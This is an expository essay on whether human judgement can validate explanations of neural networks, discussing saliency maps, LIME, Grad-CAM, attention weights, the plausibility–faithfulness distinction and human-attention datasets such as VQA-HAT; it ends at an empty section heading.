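# Can human judgement validate explanations of neural networks?

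## Explanations of neural networks and the ways of testing them

A neural network is a program that uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network often works well, but it comes with no explanation of why. Explainable AI is the field that tries to provide one. Its methods take a trained network and produce an explanation, which can be any output offered as the reason for the network's behaviour, such as a heat map, a set of highlighted words or a sentence.

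Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight and every intermediate number, but the numbers have no labels, and no single weight has to represent "snow" or "pointed ears". What the network has learned about snow is usually spread across many weights, which are also used in computations unrelated to snow. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which proposed an explanation method of that name for image networks, attributes the difficulty of interpreting networks to the fact that they do not break down into "intuitive and understandable" components. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that a fundamental understanding of why AI models produce their outputs is still missing.

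### What an explanation looks like

The usual explanation for an image is a saliency map, a heat map over the picture that marks the parts said to have influenced the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran Google's Inception network on a picture of an acoustic guitar. The network's top label was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. Their map greyed out everything except the patches that counted towards that label. The fretboard stayed visible, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

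For text, the explanation is a set of highlighted words. The same paper explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. The classifier was a support vector machine, not a neural network, but the explanation takes the same form for either. The highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

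Saliency maps and highlighted words are based on feature attribution, which gives each input feature (pixel, word or number) a score for its contribution to one output. The score can be negative. In a medical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards a prediction of flu, and "no fatigue" counts against it.

An explanation can also be a sentence. The label "wolf" might come with the text "because of the thick grey coat and the narrow muzzle". One way to produce such text is to train a second component, a generator, on explanations that people have written. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that this training favours sentences that convince people but does not guarantee that the sentences accurately describe how the model reached its label.

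### The husky and the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple model on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

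A classifier labels a photograph of a husky "wolf" because the husky is standing in snow. The features that make the animal a husky, such as its face, coat and build, are the task ground truth, meaning the features that determine the right answer. The snow is the model ground truth, meaning the features that determine the network's output, whether or not that output is right. The two can differ even when the label is correct, as when the classifier labels a wolf "wolf" because of the snow around it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) draws the same distinction and evaluates explanations against the model ground truth, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

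Two saliency maps for the husky photograph might highlight different regions, one the muzzle and ears, the other the snow. Many people would prefer the muzzle map because they would use those features to identify the animal themselves. That makes it plausible, since plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how closely it matches the reasons they would give. The snow map is more faithful, meaning that it more accurately identifies what determined the network's output. An explanation is correct if it is faithful.

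Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and gave an example of the harm in confusing them. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

The researchers knew the model ground truth for the husky classifier because they had planted it, although they knew it only approximately, since they described snow and a light background at the bottom of the picture as having the same effect. They could therefore check whether explanations led people to it. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled one husky in snow "wolf" and one wolf without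 snow "husky". Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and the same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

Most networks have no planted answer against which to check an explanation. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four explanation methods on one prediction of diabetes from a neural network. According to one method, the patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis; according to another, it counted in favour. There was no known correct explanation to show which was right.

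### How the methods produce their maps

The gradient map goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For each pixel, it measures how fast the score for "wolf" changes as the pixel's value changes slightly. This rate is the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network, from output to input, computes it for every pixel. The map is bright where the gradient is large. It shows only sensitivity to small changes, although a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at". Darkening one snow pixel slightly may barely change the score even where removing all the snow would change the label.

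Grad-CAM works further inside the network, typically at the last convolutional layer. This layer represents the photograph as a stack of coarse grids, called channels, each recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at each location. The method takes the gradient of the "wolf" score with respect to each channel and averages it over the grid, which gives one weight per channel. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero. The result, enlarged to the size of the photograph, is a soft blob that is less noisy than a gradient map and more closely tied to the label, but blurrier.

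LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, never looks inside. It cuts the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the network on every copy. Then it fits a simple stand-in model, a weighted sum over the patches, that imitates the network's outputs on those copies. In symbols, it looks for the stand-in g that minimises the sum of

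π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

over all the copies, where f(z) is the network's output on copy z, z′ is the list of patches still present in it, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of patches (ten in the guitar example) keeps the stand-in readable. The weights in g are the explanation.

A LIME map describes the stand-in, so it is only accurate about the network if the stand-in imitates the network well. Some behaviour cannot be explained by a list of present and absent patches, and Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". *LIMEtree* (2020) re-examined a husky photograph and found that LIME's output also depends on the colour used to cover the patches. A patch of snow filled with its own average colour turns off-white and still looks like snow. The paper therefore doubts that the snow was as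 important as Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested. This is a fair doubt about the map. But the network in that check had labels such as "Siberian husky" and "chihuahua", so it was not the two-label wolf detector, and the evidence that the wolf detector used snow also includes the hand-picked training set and the 60 further photographs.

Attention weights, by contrast, are part of the network's own computation. In some networks, these numbers set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. The network in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) produces a translation word by word. For each new word i, it computes a weight α_ij for the representation h_j of every source word j, and passes on the weighted sum, c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j. Training adjusts the part that computes these weights together with the rest of the network. Current language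 models use the same idea, with each token (a word or a piece of one) weighting and aggregating information from other tokens (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). Plotted over a sentence, attention weights look like highlighted words, and obtaining them takes no extra computation. Researchers have long disputed whether they explain anything.

### Three grades of evaluation

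Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the evaluation of explanations relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of testing that differ in how closely they resemble real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task with the help of the explanations. If the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers test whether doctors diagnose patients better with them. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. These tests are slow and expensive, but they measure how well the system serves its purpose.

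Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations (a forced choice), or see an input with an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct (forward simulation). In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations of varying correctness. The husky experiment also roughly fits here, since it used students and ten photographs rather than engineers and a product.

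Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It measures a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how short the explanation is or how much the output changes when a program deletes the features that the explanation marks as important. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question. Researchers have not waited for that validation before using them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 automatic metrics. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still sorts tests by the same three grades and reports that automatic tests dominate the literature.

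The grades sort tests by who takes part and how realistic the setting is, but not by which property a test measures. A forced choice between the muzzle map and the snow map is human-grounded and measures plausibility, and the muzzle map may well win. Forward simulation is also human-grounded but could favour the snow map, since someone who has learned that the network relies on snow can predict its label for the next photograph. A test without human participants does not necessarily measure faithfulness either. A program can score a saliency map by its overlap with an outline that someone has already drawn around the animal, and that score still depends on human judgement.

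### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that each introduced an explanation method, published between 2014 and 2020 at twelve large computer science conferences. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable, 58% ran a quantitative test, and 22% ran a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. The share of papers relying only on anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around a fifth.

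Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation. Plausibility, which they call "coherence", was one of the two that the quantitative tests measured most often, ahead of faithfulness, which they call "correctness". People's expectations therefore shaped far more of the evidence than the 22% suggests.

Newer counts of user studies give lower figures. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56%. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. Their sample covered fewer venues than the older count and included papers that introduced no new method, so the lower figure does not show that user studies have become half as common.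 In papers from two 2025 conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), the share with user studies was 19% to 20%, close to the older figure.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much starker figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 explainability papers in a database and confirmed human testing in 128, or 0.7%. But they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. The true share is therefore at least 0.7%, and probably much higher. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) collected 607 explainability papers with user studies, but criticised the quality of the studies. Most did not compare the explanation with a baseline or placebo, and bore little resemblance to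 real users and real uses.

People who apply these methods also have trouble checking explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked that their explanations were correct. The most common answer, given by 44%, was that they had compared them with expert knowledge. The same proportion said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

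It is natural to compare explanations with expert knowledge, since explanations are made for people. But an expert on wolves would still be inclined to accept the muzzle map and reject the snow map. Researchers have used many other human measures, including ratings, records of where people look, regions and words that people mark, and people's success at predicting a model's behaviour. For each measure, the question is whether a good score shows that the explanation is correct or only that it is persuasive.

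## Whether agreement with human judgement can show that an explanation is correct

*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) found an apparent consensus in the position papers of the time that good explanations "overlap with human intuitions", that is, resemble the reasons a person would give. One of those papers, Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), had already warned against relying on this overlap, because tests on people can give an explanation a high score for matching a user's mistaken picture of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg later stated as a rule that nobody should use people's judgement of an explanation's quality to test whether it is faithful.

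Neither paper numbers its steps, but the argument they share comes to this:

1. An explanation makes a claim about the model, namely that certain features determined its output.
2. People cannot observe the computation that makes this claim true or false.
3. They therefore judge the explanation by how they would solve the task themselves.
4. So their approval measures how far the explanation agrees with human reasons, which an incorrect explanation can do too.

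The argument also applies to automatic scores that compare an explanation with regions people outlined in advance, since the outlines record how people would solve the task. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude such human labels from tests of faithfulness for this reason, and add that an explanation has to account for a model's wrong outputs as well as its right ones.

### What the explanation claims and who can check it

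Most heat maps describe something about the model, but exactly what is often less clear than it seems. Suppose a model is just a weighted sum, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . One method might report the weights w, which measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. Another might report the products wx, which measure how much each feature added to the output. Both lists are accurate, but they can rank the features differently. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that these methods have different goals, so a test that suits one can be unfair to the other. Someone who approves of a heat map may not know which of the two quantities it shows.

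Some explanations are not meant as claims about the model. In interviews for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), an AI expert remarked that a generated explanation can add something correct that played no part in the original classification. A doctor might welcome the addition, which would be true of the patient even though it misdescribes the model. The four-step argument does not rule out such an explanation as long as nobody presents the addition as the model's reason.

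The second premise, that people cannot observe the computation, is true of large networks but not of some small models. Anyone can read off the contributions in a weighted sum with a dozen terms. The researchers who built the husky classifier also knew roughly what it used. Jacovi and Goldberg defend the premise by saying of people that "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". This overstates the case a little, because understanding comes in degrees and checking a proposed answer can be much easier than finding one. A person with no idea why a network output "wolf" can test the suggestion that it relied on the snow by painting the snow out and running the network again.

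But in that case the evidence is the network's new output, not the person's opinion of the map. A narrower version of the premise still holds. Someone who sees only an input, an output and an explanation usually cannot tell whether the explanation is correct, and nearly everyone who rates explanations in a study is in that position.

### Whether people really judge by their own reasons

The third premise is a claim about psychology, and neither position paper tests it. The most direct evidence comes from Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They used 89 photographs, 59 of which the image network ResNet-50 had mislabelled. For each photograph, 41 participants saw two candidate labels and guessed which one the network had given. With no other information, participants usually expected the network to agree with them. They chose the photograph's correct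 label 73% of the time, although the network had been right on only a third of the photographs.

Another 46 participants made the same guesses with a saliency map in view, and separate groups drew the regions that they considered important for each label. The theory is that a map pushes people towards a label to the extent that it resembles the region they would have drawn for that label. In symbols, the probability that a person settles on label c is proportional to

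P(c | x) · exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, e_c))]

where x is the photograph, P(c | x) is the expectation without a map, e is the map, e_c is the average region that people drew for c, sim measures how alike the two are, and λ is a single number fitted to the data. Across the photographs, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with what participants actually answered.

That figure somewhat overstates the support for the premise, because part of it comes from P(c | x), which the researchers took directly from the group that saw no maps. Adding the comparison with the drawn regions did lower the prediction error, by an amount unlikely to be due to chance. But participants were guessing the network's label, not judging whether a map was good. The study therefore shows that people interpret a map by comparing it with their own reasons, and it is reasonable to infer that they also approve of maps on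 that basis.

Older research on everyday explanation supports the same conclusion. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, and reports that people more readily accept explanations that are simple or fit their prior beliefs. In one experiment, people were given the case of a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and preferred "she is pregnant" to a combination of three separate causes. In a similar experiment by Lombrozo, some participants received figures showing that the separate causes were jointly more likely than the single one. Many of them still chose the simple explanation, though the preference weakened.

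This suggests that the difficulty is, if anything, greater than the fourth step implies. People approve of an explanation partly because it matches human reasons and partly because it is simple, and neither shows what the network computed.

### What happens when researchers aim for approval

Herman worried more about the effect of human ratings on a whole field than about any single rating. He distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. If tests on people favour the persuasive kind, methods that produce it score best, journals and conferences publish them, and other researchers copy them. The field then moves towards explanations that suit human habits of thought, perhaps without anyone knowing which habits. Machine translation also relies on human judges, but a bias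 towards human habits does less harm there because the aim is to match what a person would produce.

Herman reasons about what would follow if people's expectations do drive the scores, but reports no experiment. The proposed remedies are still sensible. One is to build explanations in two stages. A researcher might first fit a decision tree 40 levels deep that imitates the model as closely as possible, and check it without involving people. They would then cut the tree down to ten levels for a human reader. Comparing the two trees shows how much faithfulness was lost in making the explanation easier to read.

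The other remedy is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation method minimises, as an extra term

C · Σᵢ (y_user(xᵢ) − y_expl(xᵢ))²

where y_user is what the user expects the output to be for input xᵢ, y_expl is what the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. It may seem odd to fight a bias by adding it to the objective, since the term pulls the explanation towards the user. The advantage is that the pull becomes visible, and one can turn it down. Herman concedes that any trait missing from the formula would go on having its effect unseen, and that recording what a user knows is expensive.

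### Three causes of a mismatch

An explanation can score low on agreement with human judgement for three different reasons, and the score alone can't distinguish between them. Suppose a saliency map highlights the snow and people object that it should have highlighted the husky. The map may be wrong, because the network used the husky's face and the method failed to report it. The map may be correct, because the network reasons differently from people and did use the snow. Or the human standard may be unreliable, because the people who set it were careless or because other people would have marked something else.

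*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, draws on Gilpin and colleagues to make a similar point, that an explanation that seems unreasonable can reflect either the limits of the model or a fault in the explanation method. The human standard could also be at fault. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to scoring explanations against one person's reference explanation, since several explanations may be valid when a question is ambiguous or subjective.

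In a simple drawing task, Yang and colleagues asked 160 people to enclose the object named by the correct label, then excluded 95 of them because their drawings strayed too far from the group's average. The exclusions are defensible, because a pilot study had suggested that people who strayed were not paying attention. However, the agreed human region was partly a product of removing people who disagreed with it.

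Wang and Wang built a case in which only the model can be responsible for a low score. They fitted a simple weighted-sum model to images of handwritten digits, so that each pixel's contribution was known exactly. They scored this explanation with the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of an explanation map falls inside a box around the object, and it scored 100%. They then changed the weight of the top left pixel so that it made the largest contribution to every digit's score. This raised every digit's score by the same amount, so the model's labels did not change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing-game score fell to 0%, although the explanation was still exact.

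A corner pixel that favoured one digit would have been a better example, because a pixel that helps every digit equally does not explain why the model output "7" rather than "1". But the explanation was only meant to list contributions, and it listed them correctly both times.

The same paper gives a less clear-cut demonstration with real networks. The researchers altered photographs by amounts too small for people to notice, choosing each change to raise the score of the correct label. An untrained network, VGG-16, then labelled 99.96% of them correctly. Grad-CAM maps for this network looked much worse than maps for a trained one, and a rater would probably have blamed Grad-CAM. Nobody knows whether the maps were faithful, but the two networks clearly worked differently, so a faithful method should have given different maps.

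Wang and Wang conclude that researchers should attribute a mismatch between an explanation and human judgement to the model, not to the explanation. That holds for their digits, where the explanation was exact by construction, but not as a general rule, because for most networks it is uncertain whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Current guidance can still fail to distinguish these causes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation, lists alignment with human expectations as a desirable property of an explanation, and gives the example "The model focuses on what a human would focus on". But this example describes the model, so a correct explanation of a model that focuses on something else will lack the property.

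### How much a match is worth: an invented example

How strongly agreement with human judgement supports an explanation depends on how many models use the same features as people.

Imagine a large collection of image classifiers. Some use the object in the photograph, and the rest use the background. One explanation method is faithful. Its maps match the region that people mark with probability 0.9 if the classifier uses the object, and with probability 0.1 if it does not. A second method ignores the classifier altogether and always centres its map on the object, which gives a match with probability 0.8. If a share p of the classifiers use the object, the faithful method produces a match with probability

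0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Suppose someone picks one of the two methods by tossing a coin, and the resulting map matches the human region. The last column gives the chance that the map came from the faithful method.

| Share of classifiers that use the object | Faithful method matches | Unfaithful method matches | Chance that a matching map is from the faithful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 11% |
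| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 87.5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 52% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 53% |

If half the classifiers use the object, a match with human judgement is evidence for the unfaithful method. The two methods match equally often when the share of classifiers that use the object, p, is 87.5%, because the faithful method's match rate, 0.1 + 0.8p, then equals the unfaithful method's 0.8. Above that share, a match favours the faithful method, but even if every classifier uses the object, it raises the probability that the method is faithful only from 50% to 53%.

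Much of this comes from comparing the faithful method with a rival that always looks right. If the rival instead highlighted random patches and matched people only 20% of the time, and half the classifiers used the object, a match would raise the chance that the method is the faithful one to 71%. Agreement with people is therefore a decent way to filter out noise but a poor way to catch a map that happens to imitate people. Such maps are easy to make. Wang and Wang note that a program that traces the edges of objects, without using the network, would do well at the pointing game.

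The example also shows that agreement with human judgement can be useful when there is independent evidence that a model relies on the same features as people. That evidence rules out one of the three causes of a mismatch, so if a map misses those features, either the map or the human outline is probably wrong. This conclusion depends mainly on the independent evidence, and high accuracy alone doesn't provide it, because a classifier can identify every wolf in a test set correctly by relying on the snow.

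*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the favourable case. The study, from the US Food and Drug Administration, compared two methods of explaining a network trained to locate lesions in breast X-rays. It used synthetic images in which the position of every lesion was known. A network that has to mark a lesion's position presumably uses that part of the image. The method whose maps fell on the lesion more often also did better in the study's tests of faithfulness.

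Lago and colleagues recommend testing whether the maps are stable, then whether they are plausible, then whether they are faithful, and finally running trials with doctors. An explanation that fails on plausibility "may lack meaningful insight", they write, whatever its connection to the model. Yet the same paper describes a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A faithful map of this classifier would highlight the background, so it would score badly against an outline of the tumour. If maps had to pass the plausibility test before being tested for faithfulness, this one would be rejected and the hospital would not learn about the flaw. Lago and colleagues also ask for plausibility and faithfulness to be evaluated independently, which is better advice.

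### The case for judging explanations by people

The most natural reply, still unanswered, is that explanations exist for people. Miller argues this at length. An explanation is an exchange between someone who explains and someone who wants to know, and what counts as an answer depends on the second person's question. That question usually contains a contrast. "Why did you label this a spider?" tends to mean "why a spider rather than a beetle?", so the useful answer is that it has eight legs, not six. People also expect the explainer to select among causes. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but only the seals explain it, because everyone already knows about the oxygen.

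On this view, a complete and accurate list of a network's multiplications does not explain anything to anyone. Miller complains that researchers in the field mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He compares this to "the inmates running the asylum", since those who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help a layperson. The experts in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* reported that, in practice, technical explanations, even algorithmically correct ones, "proved unintelligible". An explanation that users cannot understand is useless to them, and only testing it on users will reveal this.

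The four-step argument stands even if all of this is true, because whether people understand an explanation is a separate question from whether it is correct. Miller treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. However, a footnote extends "truth" to facts that the listener merely considers likely, and the muzzle map would meet that standard. Miller also suggests that if the aim is to create trust, simplicity, generality and fit with prior beliefs could rank "beside or even above likelihood". This conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's position, because trust gained this way in a system whose reasons nobody has checked is the harm they warned about.

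Explanations can be false even when users make better decisions with them than without them, which is a harder test than winning users' approval. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so their decisions improve. The highlights carry information about when to trust the model, but they are false as explanations, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's output. The case is extreme, as Jacovi and Goldberg admit, but any link between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect.

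### Persuasion as the explainer's aim

In a second paper the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) moved partway towards Miller's position. They examined text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor computes the label from them. Researchers had called the selected words a faithful explanation by construction, since the predictor receives nothing else.

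However, the selection can carry information in ways readers would not suspect. For example, the selector might pick words near the start of the text for one label and near the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to guess the classifier's label from only the positions of the selected words. It was right up to 42% of the time on news stories with four possible topics, against 25% for random guessing, and up to 69% of the time on film reviews, against 50%. This does not prove that the predictor used the positions, as they note, but it shows that an explanation can be faithful in the technical sense and still mislead its readers.

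The paper rejects the obvious fix of insisting on highlights that look reasonable to people. Its example is an invented film review whose writer praises a documentary on the history of Iran but is disappointed by its length. The classifier labels the review negative because of the word "Iran" and would label it positive if the word were "Hawaii". If training has rewarded the selector for imitating highlights written by people, it will pass on "disappointed" instead, a highly plausible highlight that hides the classifier's prejudice.

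Jacovi and Goldberg therefore describe plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People explain for many purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame, or justifying themselves. Someone who justifies a decision wants to convince, while the person who asked may only want to know how the decision was made. Designers can train a network to produce convincing output, which affects the listener much as a person's justification would, even though the network doesn't want to convince anyone. They write that when the model is wrong, this incentive is the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie, so they regard pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue.

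They instead want an explanation to work the way its readers assume it does. If readers take highlighted words to be the evidence for a decision, the system should guarantee that those words do support it. Finding out what readers assume requires asking people what they take the explanation to mean, not whether they like it.

Wang and Wang go further, arguing that implausible explanations are the ones that are "really useful", because they may expose an implausible mechanism in the model. The snow map is the standard example. The developers would have learned nothing unexpected from a map that highlighted the husky's face. In the invented example, when half the classifiers use the object, a map that doesn't match human judgement has a 71% chance of coming from the faithful method. That figure again depends on the rival method producing maps that nearly always look right. Random noise is also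 implausible, so a strange map is a reason to investigate the model but does not by itself show how the model works.

Some researchers now routinely make the separation that Herman, and Jacovi and Goldberg, asked for. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, evaluates plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness separately and finds that they can diverge. Explanations that highlighted pairs of related phrases did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between how well they matched people's highlights and how far the model's confidence dropped when the highlighted text was removed. The confidence test does not settle which of the two measures to trust, because nobody can observe a language model's reasons directly and, as Sun acknowledges, researchers have yet to validate the tests of faithfulness.

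## Comparing where people look with where a network looks

Researchers can also give people the network's task, record where they look, and compare the record with a map taken from the network, without asking what they think of the explanation. A human attention map shows where people looked, or which areas they uncovered or selected, while doing a task. The participants never see the network's map, so its simplicity or attractiveness can't influence them. But like the outlines that people draw in advance, the record only shows how people solve the task.

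### Recording where people look

Most studies use eye tracking. A camera follows the eye while someone looks at a picture, and software picks out the fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Researchers turn each fixation into a soft blob, usually give longer fixations more weight, and add up the blobs.

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, reviewed the ways of collecting these maps and found faults in each. People can recognise the general kind of scene without moving their eyes, so their fixations may miss what they used to decide. They also look at faces and the centre of a picture whether or not these matter, and at places where they expected an object but found none. Fixations therefore show where people searched, whereas a network's map is supposed to show what counted towards a decision.

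The alternative is to ask people to mark the relevant areas deliberately, by outlining them, ranking pre-cut pieces of the picture by importance, or uncovering a blurred picture with the mouse. This avoids recording stray glances, but people do not always know what they relied on. For example, someone asked which part of a photograph shows that it is a desert might outline all the sand, even though a small patch would have been enough. The procedure also affects how much background the map includes. In one study, participants could select only areas inside the object's outline, so they could not mark the background at all.

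### Scoring the match

Rank correlation compares two maps cell by cell. A program reduces both maps to the same grid, for example 14 by 14, ranks the cells of each from darkest to brightest, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of cells (here 196) and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of cell i. The formula assumes that no two cells in a map tie. Identical orderings score 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. Only the order counts, so a map with one sharp peak and a map that is almost uniformly grey can get the same score. Ordinary correlation uses the brightness values themselves.

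Overlap scores compare regions. A researcher might keep the brightest 5% of each map and compute the Dice score,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A and B are the two regions. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Fixation scores look only at the places where people looked. The normalised scanpath saliency, for example, rescales the model's map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at those places. A score of 0 is chance, and a score of 1 means that these places were one standard deviation brighter than the map as a whole.

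These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Researchers therefore compute the same score between different people's maps and treat the result as the highest score the model can be expected to reach.

### VQA-HAT and the central blob

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, built VQA-HAT, a dataset of human attention maps that researchers still use. In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph. About 800 online workers saw a blurred photograph with a question and dragged the mouse over the areas that would help to answer it. Each pass made an area sharper. The pay rewarded fast work, so workers had a reason to sharpen as little as possible. For one photograph of a game, they sharpened the floor when asked about the type of surface, and the player and racket when asked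 which game it was. The dataset covers 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

Das and colleagues chose a procedure by showing the partly sharpened pictures to other people and asking them the same questions. These people answered correctly 75.2% of the time if the first workers had seen only the question, and 78.7% if the workers had also seen the answer. With the original photograph, people were right 80.0% of the time, so the sharpened areas contained nearly everything a person needs to answer. But the best procedure told workers the answer in advance, so its maps show where people find support for an answer they already have, which may differ from where they would look to find one.

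Das and colleagues then compared the human maps with the attention weights of two models, the Stacked Attention Network and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, which led the public ranking for the task at the time. The second model produces three maps, based on the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. They also tested a general predictor of eye fixations, trained on people who looked freely at pictures for three seconds, so its predictions don't depend on the question or on either model. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human maps.

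| Map | All validation maps | Human maps away from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-Attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-Attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-Attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Eye-fixation predictor | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Blob in the centre of every picture | 0.458 | zero or below, by selection |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

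Das and colleagues concluded that the models did not seem to be "looking" at the same regions as people. The blob in the table is more important for judging explanations. It matched the human maps much better than the best model's attention weights did, even though it is the same for every photograph and question and contains no information about any model. If someone had offered the blob as an explanation of that model, this test would have ranked it above the attention weights, which the model actually computed while producing its answer.

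The blob does well because people's maps are biased towards the centre. Das and colleagues suggest this is because the people who wrote the questions had looked at the photographs and tended to ask about prominent objects in the middle.

To remove this bias, they discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central blob. The last column of the table shows the scores on the remaining maps. The eye-fixation predictor's score fell below zero, and the best model now beat it, though with a score of only 0.114. They found this promising, since maps made for the question now beat a map that ignores it. However, this filter penalises a centred map as well as removing its advantage, because the remaining human maps are bright where it is dark.

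A partial correlation is a fairer correction, because it discounts the centre without discarding any maps. Let H be the human map, M the map under test and C the central blob. Then

r(H, M given C) = (r_HM − r_HC · r_MC) / √((1 − r_HC²)(1 − r_MC²))

where r_HM is the correlation between H and M, and so on. For the eye-fixation predictor, Das and colleagues report averages of r_HM = 0.497, r_HC = 0.458 and r_MC = 0.877, which give about 0.22. This is only a rough estimate, because averages over many photographs stand in for the values of each one. It still suggests that the predictor shared more with people than a preference for the centre, and that its negative score came largely from how Das and colleagues selected the remaining maps.

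Regions other than those in the human maps could also support an answer. Das and colleagues point out that any larger region containing the uncovered one would also be sufficient. People would probably also still answer correctly if random pixels in the uncovered region were blacked out. A model's map can therefore differ from a human map even when both mark enough evidence for the answer.

### One network, three human standards

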